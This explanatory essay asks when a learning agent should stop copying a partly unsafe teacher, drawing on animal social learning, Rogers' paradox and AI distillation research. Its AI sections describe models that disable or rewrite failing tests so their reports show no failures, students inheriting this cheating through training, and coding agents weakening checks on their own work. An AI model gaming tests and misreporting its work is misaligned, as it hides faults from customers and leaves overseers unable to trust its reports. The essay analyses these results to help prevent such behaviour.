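# When should a learning agent stop imitating a teacher it knows to be partly unsafe?

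## The problem of a teacher who is useful and partly unsafe

Imitation is learning a behaviour by copying another individual that already has it, rather than by trial and error. Young mammals learn from their parents what to eat and how to hunt, children copy adults, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train new models on the recorded work of people or older models. A teacher here is any animal, person or model whose behaviour a learner can copy, whether or not the teaching is deliberate. Copying saves the learner time and mistakes, but it also passes on the teacher's faults. A teacher is partly unsafe when most of its behaviour is worth copying but some of its acts would do serious harm if a learner copied them. Biologists and psychologists have studied for decades how animals and people choose what to copy from others. AI developers face a similar choice each time they train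 on demonstrations they know are flawed.

### A coding model and its teacher

Suppose a company has a coding model that writes good programs, and it trains a new model on records of the older one's work on several thousand tasks. Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. When a test fails, the older model usually finds and fixes the mistake. But in, say, one failure in ten, it switches the test off instead, and the final report shows no failures. The company knows the older model does this but cannot tell from the reports which programs are affected.

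If a learning agent copies everything its teacher does, a fault that is rare in the teacher may not stay rare in the agent. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target number and write its answer in one file, but it can also edit a second file, which holds the test. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally rewrote the test when it could not solve the puzzle. They then kept only the solutions that passed, as many developers do. Because a rewritten test always passes, this filter did not remove the cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the kept solutions.

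The team trained smaller models on this set and then let them practise on new puzzles, with a reward for passing the test. After the copying stage alone, the models hardly ever cheated. Most began cheating within 100 steps of practice, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on 96% of the puzzles. The same model did not learn to cheat when it practised without first copying o4-mini. Like o4-mini, it cheated by overwriting the test, whereas a model that discovered cheating through practice alone changed the target number in the puzzle. These were two different models, so the contrast in method is only suggestive. Llama-3.1-8B also went through both stages, but its cheating rate stayed close to zero.

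A student could instead copy nothing, but it would then lose the teacher's skills along with its faults. Students learn working habits from a teacher as well as answers. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), students trained on one collection of recorded coding work took fewer actions on new problems, and reread files less often, than students of the same size trained on another. They also solved more of the problems, although the comparison does not show that their habits were the reason. A company that refuses to train on the older model's records must teach these skills and habits some other way, and whether that is worth the effort depends on how much the student would have gained from copying.

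The company also can't wait for a teacher without the fault. Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) and found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their own work in about 2% of them. Better models may not help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several studies of cheating on tests. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, each with an exception for one developer's models, and another found that they cheat less.

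### How a model inherits behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When a test has failed, the older coding model's policy gives a probability of 0.9 to repairing the program and 0.1 to switching off the test. A rollout is one complete response or sequence of actions that a model produces by following its policy, such as everything it does on one programming task from first reading to final report.

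Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to copy a policy. The developer collects situations and the action the teacher took in each, then trains the learner to predict the action from the situation. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, describe this as reducing imitation to ordinary supervised prediction. The training signal measures only agreement with the teacher, so copying the teacher counts equally whether the teacher switched off a test or repaired the program. The method has a second weakness, which would remain even with a perfect teacher. A small error can carry the learner into a situation the teacher never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another error.

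Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes its usual purpose, which is to use a capable teacher's rollouts to train a student that is smaller and cheaper to run. The most common form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains an already trained model on example responses. When the examples are another model's rollouts, SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text. The situation is everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

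A student may pick up a single act from its teacher, or a trait, meaning a lasting tendency that appears across many prompts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless trait across its models. During training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, one reward signal favoured metaphors with goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions in them, and the habit also grew in answers given without it. OpenAI then found many examples containing the creatures in the SFT data of a later model, GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins even more often. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop in which rewarded rollouts become training examples and make the next rollouts more extreme. A harmful trait, such as a readiness to switch off tests, could spread the same way.

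Deleting the visible examples of unsafe behavior may not stop the agent from learning it. Dang and colleagues found an unsafe habit that survived such deletion, and Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering often works poorly.

Reinforcement learning, the third channel, trains a model on rewards for its own rollouts. It may seem to leave the teacher behind, but developers commonly add a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is often the same model as it stood before this stage began. In outline, training then maximises

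reward − β × (departure from the reference model),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. If the reference model learned from the older coding model, its policy already includes switching off tests, and the penalty pulls the new model towards that habit along with everything else. A reference model without the fault brings a different cost. In coding experiments described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model without any penalty learned to exploit its grader in 49.8% of cases under one system prompt. A heavy penalty suppressed the cheating, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model and so gave up most of what reinforcement learning could have gained.

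### Measuring the distance from a teacher

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

with the sum taken over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The distribution in first place supplies the weights, so the order matters.

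Take the failing test again. The teacher T repairs the program with probability 0.90 and switches off the test with probability 0.10. A student S has nearly lost the habit, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Then

KL(T‖S) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.144

KL(S‖T) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.071

The KL divergence between these two policies is twice as large in one direction as in the other. If the student gives up the habit altogether, KL(S‖T) rises only to ln(1/0.90), about 0.105, while KL(T‖S) becomes infinite, because the teacher sometimes takes an action to which the student assigns zero probability.

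*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes the two directions of KL divergence in general terms. Forward KL, with the teacher first, strongly penalises a student for failing to cover what the teacher does. Reverse KL, with the student first, penalises the student for doing what the teacher would rarely do. Ordinary SFT on a teacher's rollouts corresponds to the forward direction, so it discourages the student from dropping a fault present in the data. The reverse direction goes naturally with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the rollout and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this method gives the student guidance in the situations its own choices lead to, which plain cloning does not. Reverse KL is also the usual form of the penalty in reinforcement learning. It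 carries a comparatively small penalty for leaving out a fault, but an exact copy of the teacher still has the lowest penalty in either direction.

### When, whom and what to copy

Biologists have terms for the choices that these training methods leave out. *Social Learning Strategies*, by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, defines social learning as learning made easier by observing another individual or by interacting with it or its products. A rollout is a product, so distillation arguably fits the definition. A social learning strategy is a rule that biases when or how an individual uses what it gets from others, whether or not the individual is aware of following it.

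The review, which the biologist Kevin Laland co-wrote, sorts these strategies by whether they govern when, whom or what to copy. *When* to copy depends on the learner's circumstances. For instance, people judging whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles chose to look at other people's answers more often on the harder trials. Learners often choose *whom* to copy by age, rank or past success. *What* to copy depends on the behaviour itself, and sticklebacks and chimpanzees are among the animals that prefer a solution with a better payoff.

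For the coding model, the same questions are whether to use the older model's records only on tasks the new model cannot yet do, which older model to learn from, and which of its acts to keep. Each rule can go wrong. Kendal and colleagues mention Fijian villagers who trust a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants. A company similarly assumes that skill in one area carries over to another if it trusts a model's handling of tests because its programs are good. A payoff rule also fails if the payoff is a clean test report, because disabling a test produces one as reliably as fixing the code.

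### Three meanings of "stop imitating"

A learner that has reason to distrust its teacher can discard one behaviour and keep the rest. The new coding model would then write programs as the older one does but never switch off a test. Khalifa and colleagues achieved this in their puzzle by deleting every cheating solution before the copying stage. Cheating stayed near zero throughout the later practice, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. They could find every cheat because a computer can check arithmetic exactly, but most software can't be checked this way.

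*The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals* (Arbon, Boogert and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger step, leaving the teacher for good, in zebra finches. Young finches normally learn from their parents, but those that experimenters stressed early in life switched to learning from other adults. Early stress may be a sign that the parents are doing badly, in which case the switch makes sense. The equivalent for the company is to stop using the older model's examples and turn to another teacher, or to rewards for results.

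The third decision is to halt in the middle of a task. Goel and colleagues study learners that can do this, such as a self-driving car trained only on dry, sunny roads. In a blizzard, an ordinary imitator might attempt its normal turn and crash, while a learner that can stop would pull over. They require that the learner rarely stop in the conditions it trained in, and that in new conditions it do about as well as the teacher until it stops. Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, the first by never stopping and the second by always stopping.

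Keeping these decisions separate matters because a remedy for one can leave another unresolved. The rule that Goel and colleagues propose guards against uncertainty about what the teacher would do. It measures success by the teacher's own performance, so a coding model that copies its teacher by switching off tests would satisfy the rule and keep doing so. Discarding that habit does not settle what the model should do when it cannot fix a failing test. This is the situation in which o4-mini cheated, and a model that no longer cheats still needs a way to stop and report the failure.

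### What the comparison with animals offers

Research on animals and people offers both a record of failures and decision rules that experimenters have tested, often while controlling how hard or risky it is to learn alone. Kendal and colleagues describe social learning strategies as imperfect rules of thumb that can spread harmful behaviour. Arbon and colleagues give a case close to the coding example: black bear cubs in Yosemite National Park appear to learn from their mothers to raid bins, which brings them into conflict with people. But the mother is also the cub's natural source of other skills, which it would miss if it avoided her altogether.

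The comparison is seriously limited because an animal chooses what to copy, whereas a model's developer usually makes that choice before training starts. The developer is more like conservation staff, who sometimes choose an animal's teachers. Arbon and colleagues suggest closing picnic areas while bin-raiding mothers are nearby with cubs, which would remove the bad demonstration. They also report that captive young prairie dogs became warier of predators when they trained beside an experienced adult female, and then survived about as well as wild-reared ones. But a rule such as "copy when uncertain" relies on the learner's uncertainty at the moment of choice, so a developer who selects examples in advance must either measure the model's uncertainty or select them without that information.

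## When copying a flawed teacher pays

A company that trains a new coding model on an older one's work needs to know whether the copying is worth the risk. Let q be the share of the teacher's acts that are sound, b the value of copying a sound act, and h the harm from copying an unsafe one. Let u be the value of acting on one's own. A learner that copies everything gets, on average,

qb − (1 − q)h.

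This is more than u only if

q > (u + h) / (b + h).

Suppose, with invented values, that a test has just failed. Repairing the program is worth 1, disabling the test is worth −20 because a fault then reaches customers unseen, and the new model's own attempt is worth 0.2. Blindly copying the older model is then better than the new model's own attempt only if q, the probability that the older model repairs the program, exceeds 20.2/21, or about 0.96. The older model repairs the program 90% of the time, so copying it blindly is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and the new model would do better on its own.

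The threshold depends most on the size of the harm. It would fall from 0.96 to 0.6 if the harm from a disabled test were only 1, but doubling the value of the learner's own attempt would raise it only to 0.97.

### What a screen adds

Now suppose the company can screen the teacher's acts before the learner copies them. The screen rejects 90% of the unsafe acts and 10% of the sound ones. When it rejects an act, the learner acts on its own instead.

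| Teacher's act | What the learner does | Share of cases | Value per case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Copies | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 | 0.810 |
| Sound | Acts alone | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Unsafe | Copies | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | −20 | −0.200 |
| Unsafe | Acts alone | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |

The contributions add up to about 0.65, well above the 0.2 from working alone. The teacher is no better than before, but nearly 99% of the acts that pass the screen are sound (0.81 out of 0.82), which is above the threshold of 0.96.

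At the same false-alarm rate, the screen has to catch at least 68% of the unsafe acts before copying beats working alone. A screen that catches none of them is slightly worse than blind copying (−1.17), because it throws away good examples and keeps every bad one. Khalifa and colleagues' test-based filter had this weakness.

It also matters where the learner copies, because a teacher that behaves well on average can still be not worth copying in some situations. Suppose tests fail in one task out of five and the older model behaves well in the rest, so that 98% of its acts across all tasks are sound. Copying it everywhere is worth 0.58, while copying only where no test has failed and working alone elsewhere is worth 0.84.

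The arithmetic simplifies in two ways that matter for AI. First, it uses the same value for the learner's own attempt in every case. But o4-mini cheated on puzzles it could not solve, and a smaller student would probably fail on those too. Second, it counts each copied act only once. Khalifa and colleagues found that practice can turn a few copied cheats into a habit, so one bad training example can do much more harm than the act it records.

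### Rogers' paradox

So far q has been a fixed property of the teacher. When many learners copy one another, q depends on how many of them copy. Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that this dependence can eliminate the benefit of copying.

*Model 18*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, derives the result from a model in which everyone receives a baseline payoff. Individual learners find the right behaviour with probability p and lose c by trying, so they earn an extra bp − c, which is u in the inequality. Copiers avoid this loss and copy a random member of the previous generation. Their behaviour is right if that member was right, which has probability q, and the world has not changed since, which has probability v, so they earn an extra bqv. Wrong behaviour earns nothing extra but does no damage, so h is zero.

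Let b = 1, p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and v = 0.9. Individual learners earn 0.3. The first copier to appear among them copies someone who is right half the time and earns 0.45, so copiers have more offspring and spread. But they find out nothing new. If s is the share of copiers, then the share of correct behaviour settles where

q = (1 − s)p + sqv, which gives q = (1 − s)p / (1 − sv).

As s rises, q falls. Copiers stop gaining ground when they earn no more than individual learners:

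bqv = bp − c.

With these numbers that happens at q = 1/3. Putting this back into the equation for q gives

s = [c − bp(1 − v)] / (cv) ≈ 0.83.

Five in six individuals now copy, and everyone earns 0.3, the same as when nobody copied. Only a third of the population behaves correctly, compared with half before. The payoff the population gains from doing less individual learning equals the payoff it loses through outdated behaviour. In the tutorial's simulation of 10,000 agents, the share of copiers fluctuated around 0.8. If the world never changes, copied behaviour never goes out of date, so copiers do better than individual learners and take over.

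Adding an AI system to copy from does not remove the paradox. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people who could learn for themselves, copy each other or copy an AI that matched the population's average. Using the AI carried no penalty, yet the population ended up no better adapted than one made up of individual learners. Reducing the penalty for copying the AI or making it more reliable to copy, relative to other people, did not change this.

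The same decline appears in trained language models. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, taught successive generations of a small model, OPT-125m, where 2,000 fictional people lived. Each generation learned from a mixture of fresh statements and text written by its predecessor. When nobody moved between generations, models that trained on 30% fresh text and also inherited their predecessor's weights named the right city for 65% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained on fresh text alone. When 40% of the people moved in each generation, the inheriting models named the right city for only 28% of the people and a former city for another 21%. The models trained on fresh text alone stayed above 50%.

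These were faithful copies of statements that had once been true. Similarly, a change in the surrounding software can make an act unsafe even if the teacher stays the same.

Le extends the argument to people who can either find something out themselves, which reduces their payoff by c, or ask a model trained on what people write. Finding out is worth 1 − c, so people stop asking the model when its accuracy drops to that level, and accuracy settles there. If c is 0.3, the model ends up right 70% of the time, however good its architecture. This result holds exactly only when c is the same for everyone. When c varies around the same average, the mean payoff rises to 0.84, and the people who find learning hardest gain most. Le tested this part only in simulation.

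Biologists also disagree about how widely Rogers' result applies. *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms* simulated groups of foraging animals that learned what to eat and how to handle it. Learning by observation made them more efficient even when the environment changed quickly, and it did not generally make them parasites on others' discoveries. Watching others led to learning that would not have happened otherwise, which cannot occur in Rogers' model.

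### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers' individuals either always copy or never do. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a learner that copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. In the notation above, this critical social learner earns

bqv + (1 − qv)(bp − c).

The first term is the pure copier's payoff. The second is positive whenever the expected benefit of learning for oneself exceeds its cost, so the critical learner then does better than the pure copier. It also beats the individual learner, by qv(b − bp + c), because it avoids the cost of learning and the risk of failure whenever the copy is good. With the tutorial's numbers, a population of critical learners behaves correctly 91% of the time and has an average payoff of 0.87, almost three times as much as before. Copying no longer drives out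 the individual learning it depends on, because critical learners try to learn for themselves after each bad copy.

Enquist and colleagues also allowed for inaccurate copying, and found that critical learning is always better than pure copying and usually fitter than pure individual learning. It is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once it is common, unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or the process of copying reduces fitness much more than the process of learning alone. How often individual learning succeeds makes little difference.

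The calculation above subtracts nothing from the payoff for checking. In Le's model, people can check an answer and find out for themselves if it is wrong. Checking lowers their payoff, and finding out for themselves lowers it by c. They do better than people who always find out for themselves only if checking subtracts less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 when c is 0.3. With the same c, if checking subtracts 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Le concludes that tools which make answers easy to verify would keep both people and the models trained on their writing above Rogers' baseline.

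For a partly unsafe teacher, the timing of the check matters more than its price. Enquist's learner finds out that a copy is bad by trying it, which is harmless if a bad copy merely earns nothing. With the coding example's values, a learner that copies, suffers the harm and then acts on its own gets

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20 + 0.2) = −1.08,

hardly better than the −1.1 from blind copying. A perfect check made before the act would give 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Someone who copies a neighbour's choice of wild mushrooms faces the same difference. The check must also be able to register the harm, which a clean test report cannot do.

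### The social learning strategies tournament

Rogers' copiers choose a random individual and copy its behaviour. Rendell and colleagues (2010) compared a much wider range of rules in *Why Copy Others?* by running a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000, which received 104 entries. Each entry was a program that decided what simulated agents should do in an environment with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had small payoffs, a few had large ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time.

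In each round an agent made one of three moves:

- **Innovate** revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know.
- **Observe** showed a behaviour that another agent was performing, with an estimate of its payoff. Either could be wrong.
- **Exploit** performed a behaviour the agent already knew and was the only move that earned anything.

Every move took one round, so copying saved no time over learning alone. Agents died at random and the offspring of others replaced them. Agents that earned more were more likely to reproduce. Programs competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together in a single population under varied conditions.

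The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely through Observe, and so did the runner-up. Across the entries, programs tended to score higher if they relied more on copying and spent less time on learning of any kind. The good programs learned in short bursts when payoffs dropped, a sign that the environment had changed.

*Discountmachine* also trusted old information less. If it had recorded a payoff w for some behaviour i rounds earlier, it estimated the present payoff as

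w(1 − p)^i + m[1 − (1 − p)^i],

where p here is the estimated chance of a change per round and m the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose an agent saw a payoff of 10 twenty rounds ago, the average is 2 and p is 0.05. The estimate is then about 4.9. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote the winner so that it could only innovate, it came last in the final. The rewritten version could gain a foothold against the original only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing in every round.

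This success surprised the organisers, because copying often taught the agent nothing new. That was true of 53% of Observe moves in the paired contests, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour. Copying still won because an agent that exploits performs the best behaviour it knows, so observers see behaviours that have already been selected for high payoffs. If payoffs average 1 and follow the tournament's distribution, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five about 2.3. Copying did poorly in further simulations that removed this selection.

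However, programs that placed high in the tournament tended to produce low average payoffs when they had a population to themselves. On their own, programs that only copied could keep their payoffs up only if copying errors brought in new behaviour. In mixed populations they relied on the discoveries of others, much as Rogers' copiers do. Among the ten finalists, populations that copied more earned slightly more on average, so skilful copying can raise a population's average payoff. Among much weaker programs, more copying went with clearly lower earnings.

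### When the teacher's best act is the harmful one

In the tournament, copiers could safely rely on what demonstrators chose to do. A behaviour brought the same reward to whoever performed it, and no behaviour did damage, so the demonstrator's best act was also a good act for the copier. This may not be true of the older coding model. If its training rewarded passing tests, then disabling a failed test may be the most rewarded of the acts it has learned, which would make it more likely to demonstrate that unsafe act.

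Comparing more teachers can make this worse. *Model 19*, a companion to the earlier tutorial, describes learners that observe three demonstrators and copy the correct behaviour if any of them shows it. If each demonstrator is right half the time, the learner has an 87.5% chance of seeing the correct behaviour. But suppose the learner sees only apparent payoffs, and the act that looks best is a harmful one that each demonstrator performs 10% of the time. Observing three demonstrators instead of one then raises the chance of copying that act from 10% to 27%.

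Copying successful behaviour can also fail when teacher and learner differ. Smaldino and Velilla simulated societies made up of different groups in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (2025). They found that copying the most successful behaviour could leave the group that evolved more slowly stuck with behaviour that suited it poorly.

A behaviour can even spread because it is good at being copied, while harming those who perform it. Suppose that each individual with the behaviour passes it to k learners on average, and that each individual without it is copied by k₀. If a share x of one generation has the behaviour, the share in the next is

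xk / [xk + (1 − x)k₀].

Individuals' welfare affects this formula only through the number of learners they have. When the young copy only their parents, a behaviour that reduces how many children its bearers have also gets fewer copiers, which limits its spread. But a behaviour that harms its bearers can still spread when the young copy other adults, if it attracts enough learners, and it is then parasitic on their readiness to copy.

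Training on selected rollouts can have the same effect. Suppose a developer keeps only the programs that pass their tests, and that honest attempts pass half the time while cheats always pass. Cheats are then twice as likely as honest attempts to be kept. If they start at 1% of the rollouts and each new model reproduces its training examples exactly, their share is about 2% after one round of selection, 7.5% after three and 56% after seven. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the share after seven rounds would be only about 2%. A more skilful teacher therefore slows the spread, as long as it does not also cheat more often. A detector that removes some of the cheats also helps, but the next model learns from the ones it misses, so over many rounds the surviving cheats will tend to be the hardest to detect.

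Behaviour that harms others can spread by imitation too. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* models individuals that learn from experience whom to interact with and that imitate one another. Some are spiteful, meaning that they harm others even though doing so also harms themselves. Theorists already knew that spite can spread if spiteful individuals mostly meet individuals who are not spiteful, and so rarely harm each other. In this model, spite spread even when that tendency was partial and temporary. A learner that judges a teacher only by the teacher's own success has no reason to reject an act that harms somebody else.

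### Do people copy as much as they should?

In the models, copying a lot works well when mistakes are harmless and observation is free. People in laboratory experiments usually copy less than would be best for them. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) cites a review that counted 45 cases of this underuse across five kinds of task.

The best-known measurement comes from a guessing game. Each player gets a private clue about which of two states is the true one, sees what earlier players guessed, and then guesses, winning a prize if correct. If the earlier guesses make it more likely than not that the clue is wrong, the player should go against it. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that the average player went against the clue only when the odds that it was wrong were better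 than 2 to 1. In the working-paper version, players earned 53% of what was possible in situations where they should have followed others, little more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

The gap is probably smaller than that. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the clues from the data, although the players had been told the true figures. Errors in those estimates can make sensible players look too stubborn. They showed this by simulating players who judged the evidence correctly but sometimes made mistakes in acting on it. These simulated players also appeared to undervalue others' guesses when analyzed with Weizsäcker's method.

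Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then applied the true figures to 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments. The average player switched when the clue had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. Players earned 87% of the possible amount when they should have followed others, not far below the 93% they earned when they should have trusted their own clue. They still followed others too rarely, making the better choice only 60% of the time when it went against their clue.

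We would expect a threshold of 61% from someone who loses an extra 56% of the prize when following others leads to a mistake. The game has no such penalty, so this caution loses money in the laboratory. It could be worth having outside the laboratory, where following others can do real harm, but it would still be far too weak for the coding example, which has a threshold of 96%.

If people underuse social information because they think it is risky, those who learn from others should be more careful when acting on what they learn. Cruz y Celis Peniche tested this with 240 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants learned about two crops with uncertain yields by growing them or by watching the results of two other farmers. A third group also saw signs of each farmer's wealth, such as a cow or a truck. Everyone saw the same yields. They then chose repeatedly between the crop they thought better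 and another crop with a guaranteed return.

Participants who learned from others were not clearly more cautious than those who learned alone. The group that saw only other farmers' yields took slightly fewer risks, the group that also saw signs of wealth took slightly more, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Seeing signs of wealth did not help participants judge the crops either. Of those who saw them, 71% picked the better crop, compared with 85% of those who saw only yields and 80% of those who learned alone.

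This counts against risk perception as the explanation, though not decisively. The other farmers were anonymous names on a screen, and participants could not choose whether to learn from them, so the experiment measured trust in social information rather than willingness to seek it. Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests instead that participants in many earlier experiments may have explored for themselves because it was more fun, since only those who explored got to play.

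Agents built on language models make the opposite mistake and copy too much. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares people and artificial agents in a task where group members guess locations over 15 rounds and can copy each other's guesses. People copied 54% of the time, a standard language-model agent 77% and another version of it 86%. Two agents that used statistical search methods copied about 75% of the time, but their copying was closely tied to how much they earned. That link was weakest for the language-model agents, and the standard agent performed worse than the statistical ones.

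Frequent copying is not itself the problem. *discountmachine* relied almost entirely on copying, but it weighed every behaviour by its expected payoff before performing it. An agent that copies with little regard to payoff depends on whoever chooses its teacher to do that weighing.

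## How animals and children judge the teacher

A learner can decide what to copy partly by judging the teacher, copying individuals with a good record, high rank or good intentions and ignoring the rest. This takes less effort than examining each act, because one judgement covers many acts. But the learner has to notice signs that a teacher is unreliable and connect them with what the teacher did, and some animals fail to do this even when the signs are obvious.

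### Rats and sick companions

When a Norway rat smells an unfamiliar food on another rat's breath, it later prefers that food. Galef, Wigmore and Kennett (1983), in *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, tested whether rats would avoid the food if the other rat was ill. They fed a demonstrator rat a new food, then made the rat sick by injecting it with lithium chloride. Immediately afterwards, an observer rat spent time with the sick demonstrator. In later tests, the observers showed no aversion to the food the demonstrators had eaten.

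The observers seemed to have all the information they needed. Earlier experiments had shown that a rat can tell what a companion has eaten, and that a rat comes to dislike a taste it encounters in the company of a sick one. Galef and colleagues also found that rats could learn to avoid a food from its traces on another rat, if illness followed. Yet the observers did not combine these facts, perhaps partly because of how the preference forms. A rat acquires it by smelling the food together with carbon disulphide, a component of rat breath, and need not notice the demonstrator's condition. Agee and Monfils (2018) point out in *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration* that even an anaesthetised rat acquires the preference.

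Agee and Monfils gave rats a stronger reason for distrust by making the observers ill. Each of 24 observers learned about anise-flavoured food from one cage-mate and, two days later, about marjoram-flavoured food from another. The observers ate each food after its demonstration, and 18 of them received lithium chloride after one of the two meals to make them ill. Each observer then met both cage-mates together, after one had eaten cinnamon-flavoured food and the other cocoa-flavoured food. The observers had learned to avoid the flavour that came before their illness, but they followed the cage-mate who had demonstrated it as readily as the other. A further experiment also found no drop in the rats' general reliance on demonstrators, but it had only three observers in each group, and one bout of illness may be too little to produce an effect.

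There is some contrary evidence. Agee and Monfils mention an experiment in which rats preferred a healthy demonstrator's food to a sick one's, but another team could not replicate it. The review *Social learning in humans and other animals* reports that rats can pass on avoidance of a food, depending on whether the learner has encountered it before.

Some birds learn to avoid a food by watching another bird react badly to it. *Can video playback provide social information for foraging blue tits?* reports that red-winged blackbirds avoid feeding cups after watching demonstrators vomit, and that young chicks peck less at a food after seeing another bird wipe its beak and shake its head. *Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks* found that blue tits and great tits were less likely to attack unpalatable, conspicuous prey after watching a video of a bird of either species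 tasting such prey. Results for chickens are mixed, since *Is the hibiscus harlequin bug aposematic?* cites an experiment in which juveniles learned nothing from other chickens' disgust. In all these experiments the birds judged a food, so we do not know whether they also trusted the demonstrator less afterwards.

Rats may lack the ability to distinguish sick companions from healthy ones when learning what to eat because their food is too dangerous. Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001), in *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*, simulated up to 500 rats foraging in a world where one type of food in ten was poisonous. Genes determined whether a rat smelled its companions' breath and whether it avoided what a sick companion had eaten. When poison rarely killed, the rats evolved to try foods for themselves. When it killed about 40% of the time, they evolved to smell their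 companions and to distinguish the sick from the healthy. When it killed more than 55% of the time, they still smelled their companions but didn't distinguish the sick from the healthy, which is how real rats behave.

The main reason rats do not evolve to avoid food eaten by sick rats is that those killed by poison never return to the nest, so the others rarely meet a sick one. In a simulation by Noble and colleagues, about 13 in every 1,000 returning rats were sick when poison never killed, but only 3.3 were at 40% lethality. When they added sick rats to keep the number from falling any further, the simulated rats kept the ability to distinguish them even when every poisonous meal was fatal. This explanation holds only if poison kills quickly. When dying rats could get home first, the simulated rats evolved to avoid their food. Real rats do not avoid it, and makers of rat poison take advantage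 of this by using poisons that kill slowly.

A learner that waits to see its teachers harmed may therefore get the least evidence about the deadliest mistakes. The older coding model poses a similar problem, because its reports look the same whether it fixed a test or turned the test off.

### Doing the opposite

A learner that distrusts a teacher can ignore it or do the opposite of what it does. Forsman, Kivelä and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual preferences can be transmitted via selective social information use*, looked for this second response in pied flycatchers, which migrate to northern Finland and compete there with resident great tits. The team put a large or small symbol around the entrance of a nest box where tits were already breeding and hung an empty box with the other size of symbol beside it, so that the tits appeared to have chosen one size over the other. About 20 metres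 away, they put up two more empty boxes, one with a large symbol and one with a small symbol, both of a different shape from the symbols on the first pair. A female flycatcher choosing between these two boxes could follow the tits' apparent size preference or go against it.

Of the 103 females that chose after the tits had begun to lay, 44 copied the tits and 59 made the opposite choice. Chance could easily produce that split, so the evidence for selective copying comes from differences between the females. Older females copied more than first-time breeders, especially when they could see many eggs in the tits' nest, a sign that the tits were doing well. The largest females nearly always made the opposite choice, perhaps because larger flycatchers compete with tits for more of the same resources. But small females also tended to copy when the tits had few eggs and had hidden most of them,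 which we would not expect if flycatchers simply copied successful tits.

Forsman and colleagues argue that rejection is a distinct strategy, which researchers have missed because they usually treat copying as the only possible response. A flycatcher that ignored the tits would still match their choice half the time. One that rejects their choice matches it less often, so it is better protected if the tits chose badly.

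This protection weakens quickly as the number of options grows. Suppose one option out of n is right and the teacher picks it with probability q. A learner that picks at random among the other options is right with probability

(1 − q) / (n − 1),

which beats a blind guess only if q is less than 1/n. If the teacher is always wrong, rejection is right every time with two options but only 11% of the time with ten, against 10% for a blind guess. There are countless ways to write a program, so ruling out one bad way hardly helps to find a good one. And a partly unsafe teacher is right most of the time, so a learner that always did the opposite would do worse than one that guessed.

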